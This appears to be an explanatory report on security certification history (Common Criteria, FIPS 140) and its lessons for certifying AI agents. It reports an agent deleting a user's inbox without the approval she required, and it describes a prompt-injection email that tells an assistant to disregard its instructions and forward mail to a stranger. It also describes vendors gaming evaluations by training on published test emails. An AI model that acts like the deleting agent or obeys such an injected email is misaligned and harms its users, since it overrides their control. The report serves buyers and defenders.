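# What the history of security certification implies for certifying AI agents

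## What a security certificate says and what an AI agent is

In security certification, a body independent of a product's maker checks the product against published requirements and, if it meets them, says so publicly. Governments, banks and manufacturers use certification for firewalls, payment terminals, encryption hardware and household appliances. An AI agent is a newer kind of product in which an AI model chooses actions, such as sending an email or running a program, and carries them out through software tools. People and companies now give agents access to their mailboxes, files and accounts, and many would like more assurance than the seller's word. Whether a buyer could rely on a certificate that an agent is trustworthy depends on what a certificate can establish about any product, and on whether the agent stays the same long enough for the certificate to still describe it.

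### Why certificates exist

Most buyers cannot judge security for themselves. The economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show what happens when buyers cannot judge quality, and *Information Security Economics* (Anderson and Moore, 2008) applies his example to software. Suppose a town has 100 used cars for sale, 50 good ones worth $2,000 each and 50 "lemons" worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price settles near $1,000. Similarly, a customer who cannot tell that a $20 antivirus program is better than a $10 one may as well buy the cheaper one, and the maker of the better program loses its reason to spend money on quality.

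The largest technology companies may employ enough specialists to assess a security product themselves, but even the biggest banks do not (Anderson 2020, *Assurance and Sustainability*). Buyers without enough specialists need a third party to supply the information they lack.

A used-car seller knows the car's quality, so a certifier would only have to pass that knowledge on. Anderson and Moore point out that in some cases even the vendor does not know how secure its software is, so a software certifier has to find out, on a limited budget. A clean report means that competent people looked for a certain time and found nothing bad enough to refuse the product.

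Buyers of agents are in this position now. Anthropic, which sells agents, conceded in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist attack or how reliably they admit uncertainty. Each company tests its own agents by its own methods, and no outsider verifies the results.

### From application to certificate

A small company that makes a VPN client, a program that encrypts the traffic between a laptop and an office network, might want to sell it to government offices that buy only certified products. The company, called the vendor, therefore applies to a scheme. A scheme is a body, together with its rules, that approves laboratories, reviews their reports and issues certificates.

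The vendor first decides which part of the product the laboratory will examine, called the target of evaluation. It might include the encryption and the login but leave out the server that delivers updates. The vendor then writes a Security Target, a document that states this boundary and the security claims for the laboratory to check. The vendor can take most of these claims from a Protection Profile, a standard set of security requirements for a category of product, if one exists for VPN clients.

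Next the vendor hires an accredited laboratory, a testing firm that the scheme has approved. The vendor usually chooses and pays the laboratory, which creates a conflict of interest. The laboratory reads the documents, installs one exact version of the client with specified settings (the evaluated configuration), runs its tests and writes a report. The scheme reviews the report and decides whether to publish a certificate, which is a statement that this named product met these named requirements when an approved body examined it.

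*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes the same sequence in general terms. Someone sets requirements, someone gathers evidence, and someone decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The formal statement, called an attestation, is issued only after that decision. A test report is only evidence, so a vendor may truthfully advertise its product as "laboratory tested" without holding any certificate.

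The resulting statement is narrow. In a draft of the standard behind Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT products, ISO/IEC advises purchasers to check which properties were evaluated and by which methods, because knowing that a product was evaluated is meaningless without those details. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard meant to make coffee pots electrically safe, which fails in that aim if it covers the cord but ignores the heating element. A certificate is also not a warranty. The international definition of attestation, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, includes a note that such an assurance does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

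Other kinds of assurance look similar to a buyer but rest on different evidence. In a process audit, an auditor examines a company's written policies and procedures and checks whether staff follow them. Certification to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, relies on this kind of audit. The certificate names an organisation and the range of activities audited, so a vendor can hold one even if no laboratory has tested its product. In a self-declaration, the vendor states that its product complies, without an outside test. Carnahan and Phelps consider this suitable where a failure would do little harm, where there are penalties for false declarations, or where someone can remove bad products from the market. European law, for instance, accepts self-declaration for toys, and the vendor places the CE mark on them.

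A scheme may also keep checking products after it has certified them. The US regulator of radio equipment requires its certifiers to take samples of certified devices from suppliers or shops and examine them again. This can show whether later units differ from the one tested in the laboratory. Copies of a software version are identical, but a new version is a different program, and a scheme designed to sample manufactured units does not by itself catch that change.

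### The parts of an agent

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools to take a range of actions at its own discretion. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a shorter definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

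The loop starts when a message arrives or a timer goes off. The software around the model combines standing instructions, stored notes, tool descriptions and the user's request into one long text and sends it to the model. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to search the inbox. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches its step limit.

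The software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses it more broadly, for everything that mediates between the model's output and an action in the outside world. The broader sense is more useful for certification.

| Part | In an email assistant | A change that alters its behaviour |
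|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads messages and chooses the next step | A new model treats "tidy up" as permission to delete, where the old one archived |
| Harness | The program that runs the loop and supplies the standing instructions | An update drops the rule "ask before deleting" |
| Tools | Functions for searching, sending and deleting mail | The vendor adds a payment tool, and the assistant can now settle an invoice |
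| Permissions | Settings that allow an action, block it or require approval | The user, tired of prompts, switches "send" from "ask" to "always allow" |
| Memory | Notes and past conversation that the harness keeps | A stored note from March leads the assistant to ignore a sender in June |
| Skills | Add-ons, often by third parties, with new instructions or tools | A newsletter skill leads the assistant to click unsubscribe links |

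Skills are less predictable than ordinary plug-ins, which contain code that does the same thing each time. A skill, as Pirch and colleagues explain, mainly describes in words how to reach a goal, and the model selects which tools to use as it runs. The same skill can produce different actions depending on the model, the task and the other text in the model's context, so a laboratory could read every line of a skill and still not know what the agent will do with it.

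The harness can matter as much as the model. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of programming tasks once developers placed it in an agent loop. That result concerns competence, but a case from February 2026 concerns conduct. It involved OpenClaw, the most visible open-source agent, which by its own description "holds credentials, reads mail, and runs commands on real computers". Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that when Yue pointed it at her real inbox, it deleted the contents without asking, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

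Yue had told the agent to suggest deletions and take no action until she approved. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes posts in which she explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction disappeared in the process. Compaction is a step in which the harness condenses the accumulated text to fit the model's limit. She was not sure this was the full explanation, because she had earlier removed the lines telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one. If she is right, the agent became destructive because of the amount of mail, and a laboratory testing it on a modest sample inbox would have seen the same good behavior that Yue saw during the trial weeks.

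A target of evaluation that included only the model would thus miss much of what determines an agent's behavior. Liu concludes that an evaluator must examine the model together with its tools, memory, permissions, loop and recovery procedures. Anthropic adds the environment, because the same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a private phone. But a wider boundary includes parts the vendor does not control. Users always supply the inbox, and they often install the skills and set the permissions.

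### Security and trustworthiness

Nobody attacked Yue's assistant, but many security tests of agents deal with a different danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in an agent's inputs so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Anthropic's example is an assistant that searches an inbox and finds an email telling it to disregard its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A vulnerable model might comply. The weakness comes from the agent's loop, which passes the user's request and the stranger's email to the model as parts of one text. Pirch and colleagues note that a warning in the standing instructions is only guidance to the model, and later text can override it. A permission setting that the harness enforces in code cannot be overridden this way.

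For comparison with older products, security means resisting an attacker. Trustworthiness includes security and also requires the agent to act as its user intends when no attacker is present. An assistant that ignores every malicious email but empties the inbox against its user's wishes is secure but not trustworthy. Official usage of "security" is sometimes broader. NIST's security risks include an uncompromised model that damages data while pursuing the wrong objective, though NIST lists this separately from adversarial attacks and planted backdoors. A buyer who sees "secure" on a certificate would have to find out which of these risks the laboratory tested for.

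The two properties also differ in how easily they can be written as requirements. Carnahan and Phelps want standards to be precise, with requirements that can be verified objectively. "The assistant shall not delete mail without the user's approval" would qualify, but "The assistant shall do what the user wants" would not, because users want different things and often leave them unsaid. Anthropic, writing as a developer, says that an agent that stops at every possible question loses the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that always carries on will sometimes misread its user. The right balance depends on the person and the task. A scheme could still certify a list of specific behaviours, which could be valuable, but calling the agent "trustworthy" on the mark would overstate what had been certified.

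### Cost, lag and gaming

Three measures allow a comparison between certification schemes and show what each would mean for agents.

Cost is the money and staff time that certification takes, including the laboratory's fee, engineers' time on documents and questions, any changes the laboratory demands, and the repetition of all this for later versions. A commercial vendor can recover the cost through its price, but a volunteer project that gives its software away cannot. If buyers insist on a certificate, the project may lose them to a worse product with a larger budget. Certification would then favor wealthier vendors, which would not help with the lemons problem.

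Lag includes both the time between a version being ready and being certified, and the difference between the certified version and the one in use. Even a small change can create that difference. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* gives the example of a product whose Common Criteria certificate no longer applies once it moves from version 1.0 to 1.0.1, although a separate process exists to extend the certificate. The rules of Common Criteria (2004) distinguish the certified version, a changed version, and a maintained version, which has gone through that process and shares the original certificate. A changed version can be a new release, the old one with bugs fixed, or the same software in a new operating environment. By that standard, an email assistant changes when its vendor replaces the model, and arguably when its user moves it to another computer.

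In point-in-time certification, a laboratory examines one fixed version once. After every security fix, buyers must then choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. Continuous certification uses repeated tests or evidence to keep the certificate valid as the product changes. This shortens the delay in certifying changes but requires more testing. Schemes can limit the extra work by automating the tests, but a vendor that faces the same automated test every week has many chances to learn what it checks.

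Gaming means meeting the letter of a test, or shaping its scope, without gaining the property the test is meant to show. Anderson describes vendors who write Protection Profiles around the things they can do easily, so that an evaluation might cover the code that starts a machine but leave out most of its operating system. The vendor of an AI email assistant could submit it for evaluation with the delete tool switched off, then sell it with the tool switched on. Or the vendor could train the model on a published collection of injection emails until it recognised those and few others. Neither trick would require a false statement. A careful buyer could discover the first by comparing the evaluated configuration with the settings on delivery, but only tests the vendor had not seen would reveal the second.

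## Common Criteria: evaluating one fixed version of a product

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, so vendors and buyers of firewalls, routers and operating systems have been trying for decades to apply a slow evaluation to software that keeps changing. This would be harder still for an AI agent with weekly releases.

### From the Orange Book to Common Criteria

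Before the 1960s, computers were kept in locked rooms that few people could enter. Time-sharing then let several people use one computer at once. Baker's case study for Microsoft, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, traces security testing to this change, because defense and intelligence agencies now had to keep classified data from ordinary users of the same machine. Agencies at first asked for computers with special security features that ordinary commercial products could not provide. According to Microsoft's *The Importance of the “Evaluated Configuration” in Common Criteria Evaluations*, they received very expensive proposals for custom systems that largely lacked support.

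The US Defense Department then published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria for judging commercial products. Schafer's personal account of that work, *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, dates the first published draft to May 24, 1982. The final draft, dated August 15, 1983, had an orange cover, and the criteria became known as the Orange Book. The National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated the products itself. Both the government and vendors invested heavily, but they eventually largely abandoned the criteria and the security model behind them, as Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

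Users of those early criteria complained that evaluations were too slow for product cycles, that vendors bore the costs, and that the certified configurations differed from what people ran. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, finds the same complaints across forty years and three sets of criteria. Patel suspects the cause is this form of certification rather than any particular standard.

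In the 1990s governments merged the American requirements with European and Canadian ones to create Common Criteria, so that vendors could build to one framework instead of several. Five countries agreed in 1998 to accept each other's certificates, and more than thirty now belong to the arrangement. The United States runs its scheme through the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NSA and NIST founded in 1997. Commercial laboratories, which vendors choose and pay, took over the evaluator's work from NSA. According to *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, federal policy from July 2002 required evaluated security products for systems that hold classified information or support intelligence work, so vendors needed a certificate to make those sales.

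### The steps of an evaluation

Suppose the maker of the VPN client applies to NIAP. Besides the Security Target, it has to write a specification of the product's security interfaces, records that identify the exact build, and instructions for administrators. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to complete the documents before testing could begin. Newcomers often did not know how much paperwork to expect. Under US policy, the product's encryption algorithms also need separate validation from NIST, where NIST offers it.

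The evaluator then sets up the product by following the vendor's instructions, which are supposed to lead any competent administrator to the evaluated configuration. Patel, who performed evaluations at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, reports that steps were sometimes missing or out of order and that a mistake could end in a factory reset. An ordinary administrator would be less likely to succeed, since the evaluator at least has the Security Target and the test plan.

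Most tests check that the product refuses something. The evaluator might present an invalid chain of the digital certificates that servers use to prove their identity, then watch the network traffic to see whether the device rejects it for the right reason. In other tests, the evaluator offers one encryption method at a time and compares what the device accepts with the list in the Security Target, or changes a setting, restarts the device and checks that the setting still applies. For each test, the evaluator keeps traffic recordings and screenshots tied to the exact build so that a reviewer could reconstruct the result.

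A correct refusal is harder to document than a successful action. If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows only that the connection closed, and the reviewer has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes for the reason. The problem would be worse with an agent. If an email assistant does not forward ten messages to a stranger, it may have resisted an injected instruction to do so, or it may never have opened the email that contained the instruction.

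After these tests, the laboratory does a vulnerability analysis, in which it searches public sources for known flaws that might apply to the product and tries to exploit the likely ones. It records its verdicts in an Evaluation Technical Report. NIAP's validators review the results as the laboratory completes them, and if the validators are satisfied, NIAP issues the certificate. Buyers can read the Security Target and a shorter certification report, but the technical report, which has most of the detail, stays confidential.

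### Assurance levels and exact conformance

Common Criteria originally graded evaluations on seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, with higher levels requiring more analysis and evidence. The descriptions below condense a GAO summary, and the counts come from a list of 186 validated products in Route Fifty's *Under attack*, a 2007 news report on the scheme's critics.

| Level | What the evaluation involves | Products |
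|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent tests against a specification, where threats are not serious | 5 |
| 2 | Low to moderate independent assurance | 90 |
| 3 | Spot checks of the vendor's tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious flaws | 33 |
| 4 | An independent search for obvious flaws | 53 |
| 5 | A rigorous development method, and resistance to moderately capable attackers | 3 |
| 6 | Resistance to highly capable attackers | 0 |
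| 7 | A formal design, and complete independent confirmation of the vendor's tests | 2 |

The level indicates how rigorously the laboratory examined the claims in a product's Security Target, so a product with few security claims can hold a higher level than one with many. NIAP warned buyers that they could not judge a product's robustness from the level alone.

Critics thought the lower levels nearly worthless. Even level 1 includes independent tests, so Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, exaggerated when he told Route Fifty, "You are testing the paperwork." When Microsoft (2002) announced a certificate for its Windows 2000 operating system, it described testing that extended to the source code. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued more precisely that even the higher levels require the code to match its specification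 closely but don't require a search of the code for bugs, so a buyer can be confident in the specification but not in the program.

The United States has since replaced the levels with exact conformance. Every product in a category now has to meet exactly the requirements of the same Protection Profile, and the laboratory follows test steps published in advance. This makes certified products in a category easier to compare, but as Patel notes, it rules out a deeper examination for products that need one. Much of the world still uses the levels, and Europe has its own framework.

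In 2006 GAO found that a vendor could remove a security function from the evaluation after the laboratory discovered a flaw in it, and then had to fix only the flaws in what remained. Exact conformance also prevents this for any function that the profile requires. The evaluation still does not cover functions that the profile omits, so much depends on who writes the profile. A profile for email assistants could, for example, require approval before deletion but omit the handling of stored notes.

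### Cost and delay

GAO charted sample costs and durations that laboratories gave it for evaluations at levels 2 to 4, on axes that ended at $350,000 and 25 months. Jackson reports in *The Common Criteria* that Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations for a security vendor, cited studies in which a typical evaluation could take two years and cost $250,000. Aiming for level 4 instead of level 2 could double a product's development time.

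Vendors often put the cost in the millions of dollars. Their figures may differ from the laboratories' partly because a laboratory's bill leaves out the vendor's own engineers. The two sides also measured time differently. According to GAO, vendors counted from when they decided to seek a certificate until they received it, while laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. The vendors' measure is more useful to a buyer, who has to wait through the whole process.

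The delay affected what agencies could buy. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 told GAO that the versions on NIAP's list were not the most current, and 7 said the list lacked products they needed. A Cisco manager quoted in Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006), a news report on the audit, said that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved and that the process should take six months at most.

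Some of the delay arose inside the scheme. In fiscal year 2005 NIAP lost about ten validators, and new validators needed 12 to 24 months of training to become proficient. Meanwhile the number of products in evaluation grew from about 20 in fiscal 2002 to 142 in February 2006. More laboratories would not have solved this, because every report still had to pass through NIAP. A scheme for AI agents would probably have even more trouble with staffing, since it would compete with AI companies for people who understand how models fail.

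Little has changed in two decades. Patel estimates that an evaluation today takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Microsoft, for example, applied to Spain's scheme on December 10, 2024 to certify two versions of Windows 11, Windows Server 2025 and a related product. It supplied a 251-page Security Target (Microsoft, 2025). The laboratory delivered its technical report at the end of September 2025, and the Spanish certification body's *Certification Report* (CCN, 2026) is dated January 15, 2026. The process took thirteen months, including three and a half after the laboratory's report, while Microsoft issues security updates for Windows every month.

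Many vendors decided this was not worth the trouble. Smith examined 860 evaluations from 1984 to 2005 and found that only 30 percent of vendors had more than one product evaluated. Of those that had taken part since 2002, 49 percent appeared to have dropped out, even after he allowed for mergers and business failures. Yet the annual number of evaluations rose from 129 in 2004 to 240 in 2006, so other vendors evidently found the certificate useful. Jackson also relays Smith's advice to check whether competitors are getting certified, because a vendor may gain nothing from certification if its rivals do without it.

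### Where evaluations fail

Patel sorts the failures into nine classes, which follow an evaluation from its first document to the years after the certificate.

| Class | An example of the failure |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The Security Target leaves out the functions that customers use most |
| Protection Profile | The profile requires local storage for audit records, and the device has none |
| Claims | The Security Target lists twelve encryption options, and the device offers nine |
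| Evidence | The vendor cannot connect a version number to the build it delivered |
| Cryptography | The vendor cannot explain how a chip it bought generates random numbers |
| Test coverage | The laboratory tests a device thoroughly as a server and thinly as a client |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack |
| Instructions | Administrators never learn that a separate guide to the certified settings exists |
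| Drift | The product and its settings change after certification |

These classes come from one evaluator's experience at one laboratory and from public documents, and Patel makes no claim about how often each occurs. Seven of the nine result from decisions that a product team could have made differently. For instance, a vendor could run the published tests on its own build before the laboratory does. The other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, are problems of the certification model, and better preparation can only reduce them.

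The vendor's first important decision is where to draw the boundary. If the boundary includes a library from another company, the laboratory may ask for design documents that the vendor does not have, and the evaluation stalls. If the boundary is too narrow, the certificate excludes parts that customers rely on. The vendor can also assign a function to the product's surroundings. For example, it might state in the Security Target that the customer's own directory server handles logins. The laboratory then assumes that logins work and does not test them. Each assumption may be reasonable, but together they can leave the laboratory little to examine.

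An agent vendor could declare the model part of the product's surroundings and submit only the harness, since the model often comes from another company and runs on that company's servers. The laboratory would then examine the permission settings while assuming that the model makes sensible choices within them. A buyer who read only the product's name on the certificate would not know that the evaluation had excluded the model.

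Vulnerability analysis has two limits that few buyers would guess. In an evaluation against a Protection Profile, the laboratory considers an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, but the products that governments certify tend to attract more capable attackers. The laboratory also searches public sources for known flaws by component name, so if nobody tells it that a device contains an outdated encryption library, the evaluator has no reason to look up that library's flaws. Patel recommends a complete list of components, which would fix this.

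No procedure can guarantee that an evaluator will find a flaw nobody has discovered. Success depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, and the vendor who pays the laboratory has little reason to want more of any of them. Patel's standard example is a certified card terminal that researchers defeated with a paperclip. In Route Fifty's report, Shapiro described vendors who moved to a second evaluator when the first would not give them what they wanted. For an agent, the public search would find known bugs in the harness but do little against an injection email that an attacker has yet to write.

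### Patching or staying certified

A product begins to drift from its certified version on the day the scheme issues the certificate. Microsoft announced the certificate for Windows 2000 on October 29, 2002, more than two and a half years after the product went on sale in February 2000. At a House hearing the following year, Eugene Spafford, a security researcher at Purdue University, pointed out that Windows 2000 had repeatedly proved vulnerable to worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. Microsoft had issued more than 100 patches for it, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry debate the value of Common Criteria*. Some of those patches must have come before the certificate, but each later one left agencies that required certified software to choose between the certified version and the patched one.

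In principle, NIAP can extend a certificate to a changed version of the product by validating only the changes. This helps if the changes are few and the review is quick. But Patel observes that attackers start using a flaw as soon as they know of it, however long the scheme takes to review the patch. Organizations therefore end up with some patched machines that have no valid certificate and some certified machines that are still exposed.

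Settings also change over time. An administrator might switch on an old encryption method for one aging client, or forget to switch off an option used in troubleshooting. The device keeps working, without any warning that the certificate no longer applies. Patel's highest-ranked remedy is a built-in command that would show an administrator whether the device is still in its evaluated configuration. Some vendors already supply tools that do this.

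An agent's harness could include a similar command that compares the current model, permissions and installed skills with those on the certificate and reports any difference. Users of an email assistant would probably see a difference within days of installing it. The command would at least keep them from relying on a certificate that no longer applies, but they would still need some other assurance about their current configuration.

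### Requirements for software that learns

Exact conformance works because the requirements are lists. A Protection Profile names the permitted encryption methods, protocol versions and key sizes, and the evaluator checks them one by one. A machine-learning component has no such list of behaviors. Its developers train it on examples, and the rule it follows is spread across millions or billions of numerical weights. Patel considers it unclear what to require even of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, or how a laboratory should check that the requirement is met.

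Suppose a profile required an email assistant to "reject malicious instructions." The evaluator could send it a thousand injection emails and count the failures, but an assistant that resisted all of them might still obey the next one if it were worded differently. A router that rejects an old protocol version will keep rejecting it, because its code contains a rule to do so. The laboratory could report the assistant's success rate on the sample, but Common Criteria requires a yes-or-no verdict. New weights would also make the result out of date, even if the vendor had changed nothing else.

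Even in ordinary products, features that work separately can fail in combination. Laboratories test requirements one at a time, and Patel notes that the published tests have no step for examining, for example, how resuming an earlier connection interacts with checking for withdrawn credentials. If Summer Yue's explanation of her deleted inbox is right, this sort of combination caused the failure. The instruction to wait for approval and the step that shortened long conversations each worked alone, but together they removed her protection.

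Frequent releases also make it harder to decide what a scheme should certify. If a product changes weekly, its users will have moved on to a much later version by the time a laboratory finishes evaluating one. Patel considers two alternatives. A scheme could certify the vendor's process for producing releases and examine a sample of them, or it could certify a small, stable core and accept that everything else will change. Patel thinks neither is ready to use.

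The second option has some appeal for agents. The core could be the harness code that enforces permissions, and a laboratory could test a rule such as "block every deletion the user has not approved" much as it tests a router. The certificate would remain valid if the vendor replaced the model but left the core unchanged. But it would cover only the actions that the core can block. An assistant with permission to send mail could still send a foolish or harmful message.

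### What a certificate predicts

In 2006 GAO found that NIAP had no data to show whether certified products have fewer security flaws than others. Laboratories knew which flaws they had found and which ones vendors had fixed, but nondisclosure agreements kept NIAP from collecting that information. GAO recommended publishing summary figures, and the Defense Department agreed, saying NIAP had begun to gather them. A year later Shapiro told Route Fifty that the evidence so far suggested certification was a waste of time and resources, but that he would be happy to see evidence to the contrary.

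The sec-certs project, which Patel recommends as the source for rates, has since tried to answer the question from public records. It gathers certification documents in bulk, matches published vulnerabilities to certified products and tests whether assurance levels predict them. This documents the flaws that come to light after certification, but the counts are hard to compare because researchers examine some products far more closely than others. A certified product with no published flaws may be secure, or researchers may not have looked at it.

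Products certified at high assurance levels can still have flaws that the evaluation missed. ROCA, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2017, affected how widely used chips generated keys for RSA, a common encryption method. An attacker could calculate the secret key from the public one. Laboratories had certified some of these chips at high levels, where the analysis is meant to establish resistance to highly capable attackers. Patel lists two similar discoveries in products certified at high levels, TPM-Fail and Minerva. The ROCA attack needed new cryptographic research, and it would be unfair to expect a laboratory to do that research within the budget of one evaluation. But a buyer could have taken the high level to mean that such an attack was infeasible.

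The worm infections of Windows 2000 are weaker evidence against certification than they first appear. A worm may enter through a function that the evaluation did not cover, or through settings that the evaluated configuration forbids. In either case, the certificate was accurate about what the evaluation covered, but an agency using the product could still have infected computers.

Such arguments are hard to settle when the vendor's code and the laboratory's report are both confidential, because outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation. Shapiro wanted the full trail of evidence made public, including source code, and saw open-source software as a chance to do this. Outsiders could examine the harness of an open-source agent, but to repeat the tests they would also need the same model. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can change or withdraw it.

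### Benefits and lessons for AI testing

Participants in evaluations did report benefits. NIAP officials told GAO that laboratories found software flaws in nearly all products and that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes. One laboratory found documentation errors in all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed software, which could also benefit products they never submitted. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit, most often help in deciding what to buy. Nine agencies valued the thorough documentation.

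The figure of two or three fixes is an estimate by officials of the program under audit. At $250,000 per evaluation, the typical cost in the studies that Smith cited, it implies roughly $80,000 to $125,000 per fix. Mary Ann Davidson, Oracle's chief security officer for server products, told the House hearing that finding even one flaw more than paid for an evaluation. This is believable for a database that thousands of companies depend on. Route Fifty reported that Chris Klaus of Internet Security Systems, a much smaller company, called the cost "extremely burdensome" at the same hearing. Paller objected that a vendor could spend the same money on improving the product directly.

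Baker judges security standards and testing to be "at best a partial success" after sixty years, but still the closest thing anyone has to an answer. Baker attributes the failures partly to politics and policy, and expects that history to help predict how AI safety standards will succeed or fail. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, an overview of this and seven other case studies, reports that a testing regime's early design choices reflect the moment in which its founders made them, and that later officials find them hard to scale down or undo. Common Criteria fits this pattern, since the Orange Book served defense buyers who wanted assurance about a particular computer system, and a certificate today still names a particular version. If the first scheme for AI agents also certified fixed versions, it could be hard to replace once purchasing rules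 referred to it.

Microsoft also recommends testing whole systems as well as models, and making test results easier to interpret for the people who use them. It observes that testing in cybersecurity may serve more to inform decisions about risk than to trigger enforcement. A Common Criteria certificate informs such decisions poorly because it reduces months of work to a pass. Patel would like certificates to include the evaluated configuration in a form that software can check, and to indicate which requirements the laboratory tested thoroughly and which it barely tested. Laboratories already have most of this information, but Patel is less sure that purchasing offices would read it.

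## FIPS 140: validating cryptographic modules, including open-source ones

FIPS 140, a US government standard, applies only to the part of a product that performs the cryptography, and a vendor can leave that part unchanged for years while updating the software around it. Makers of encryption software have done this for about two decades. Patel thought it was too early for schemes to take a similar approach, certifying a small, stable core and letting the rest of a product change.

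### Modules and levels

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data and manages the secret keys, within a boundary that the vendor defines. In the VPN client, the module might be a single library of encryption functions, excluding the login screen, the updater and the code that handles network traffic. NIST and a Canadian agency run the scheme, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), and call certification "validation". Federal agencies that protect sensitive data with cryptography must use validated modules. NIST regards data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext, according to its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

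The standard has four levels, and each one adds to the level before it.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms in ordinary production-grade equipment, with no special physical protection |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that reveal tampering, and operators who prove that they hold an authorized role |
| 3 | A module that detects attempts to open it and erases its keys, and operators who prove their individual identity |
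| 4 | Tamper detection around the whole enclosure, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Most of the requirements added at higher levels concern an attacker with physical access to the device, so they matter little for a library that runs on somebody else's computer. A level 1 module may use the same algorithms as a level 4 module. As with Common Criteria, a buyer who looks only at the level number could easily misread it.

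### Testing an algorithm by its answers

Many cryptographic calculations have one correct answer for each input. SHA-256, for example, condenses a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. The fingerprint of the three letters "abc" must begin with ba7816bf in hexadecimal. A program that produces anything else is wrong, and the evaluator doesn't need to use judgment.

In NIST's algorithm tests, the vendor declares which algorithms its module implements, and a NIST server sends inputs for each one. A small test program feeds the inputs to the module and returns the outputs, which the server compares with the correct ones. Some tests use each output as the next input, thousands of times over, which can expose errors that occur only for rare values. Random number generators can also be checked against a correct answer, because the tester replaces the source of randomness with fixed values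 and therefore knows what sequence should follow.

Vendors can practice on a free demonstration server, according to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a talk from the testing laboratory Lightship Security. This does little harm to the test because the server can keep generating new inputs, and the easiest way to answer them all is to implement the algorithm correctly. A test of AI agents that used a fixed set of injection emails would not have this protection against gaming.

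Automation also makes very large tests practical. Geomys, a company that maintains open-source cryptography for the Go programming language, received an algorithm certificate with 3,366 rows for one module (Geomys, *Go and FIPS 140 February update*, 2026). The certificate is so long because the module has many algorithms and runs on many combinations of operating system and processor.

An algorithm certificate covers only the calculations. Under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, NIST warned vendors that a product does not comply merely because it implements an approved algorithm and has an algorithm certificate. Module validation also covers how the module stores keys, who may use which functions and what happens when something fails. Go's *FIPS 140-3 Compliance* describes some of the resulting checks. When a program starts, the module checks its own code in memory against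 a checksum computed when it was built. It also runs its algorithms on inputs with known answers, at startup or on first use, and checks that the two keys in each new pair match. This last check can double the time needed to generate some kinds of key.

### From laboratory to certificate

If the VPN vendor wants its encryption library validated, it hires one of 23 accredited laboratories. The laboratory reads the design documents and source code, runs the algorithm tests and checks the module's functions. The source of randomness needs separate approval, because an algorithm offers no protection if an attacker can guess the numbers used to make its keys. At some point the vendor freezes the code, including any components from other companies, so that the laboratory and NIST examine the same version.

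While the laboratory tests the module, the vendor can have it included on a public list of implementations under test. NIST calls the list a marketing service and does not know when a laboratory will finish. The laboratory then submits its report with a signed recommendation. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the next steps. NIST collects its fee, quickly checks the report for obvious problems and puts it in line for a reviewer. The reviewer sends comments to the laboratory, which may have to run more tests or revise documents, and this can take several rounds. After a final check, NIST assigns a certificate number and publishes the validation, which normally lasts five years.

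In October 2025 Lawlor estimated that the whole process took 13 to 15 months for a level 1 module, including two to four months of testing. He told vendors that a module must meet every requirement to be validated.

NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) explains that laboratories and NIST charge separately. In fiscal year 2017, NIST charged $6,000 for a new level 1 module and $15,000 for level 4, plus an additional fee for deficient reports. These fees are a small part of the total. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, a market analysis of hardware security modules, estimates that validation can easily cost more than $200,000 with the laboratory and consultants included. Under the rules for 2026, NIST also charges vendors for resubmissions that fix a published vulnerability.

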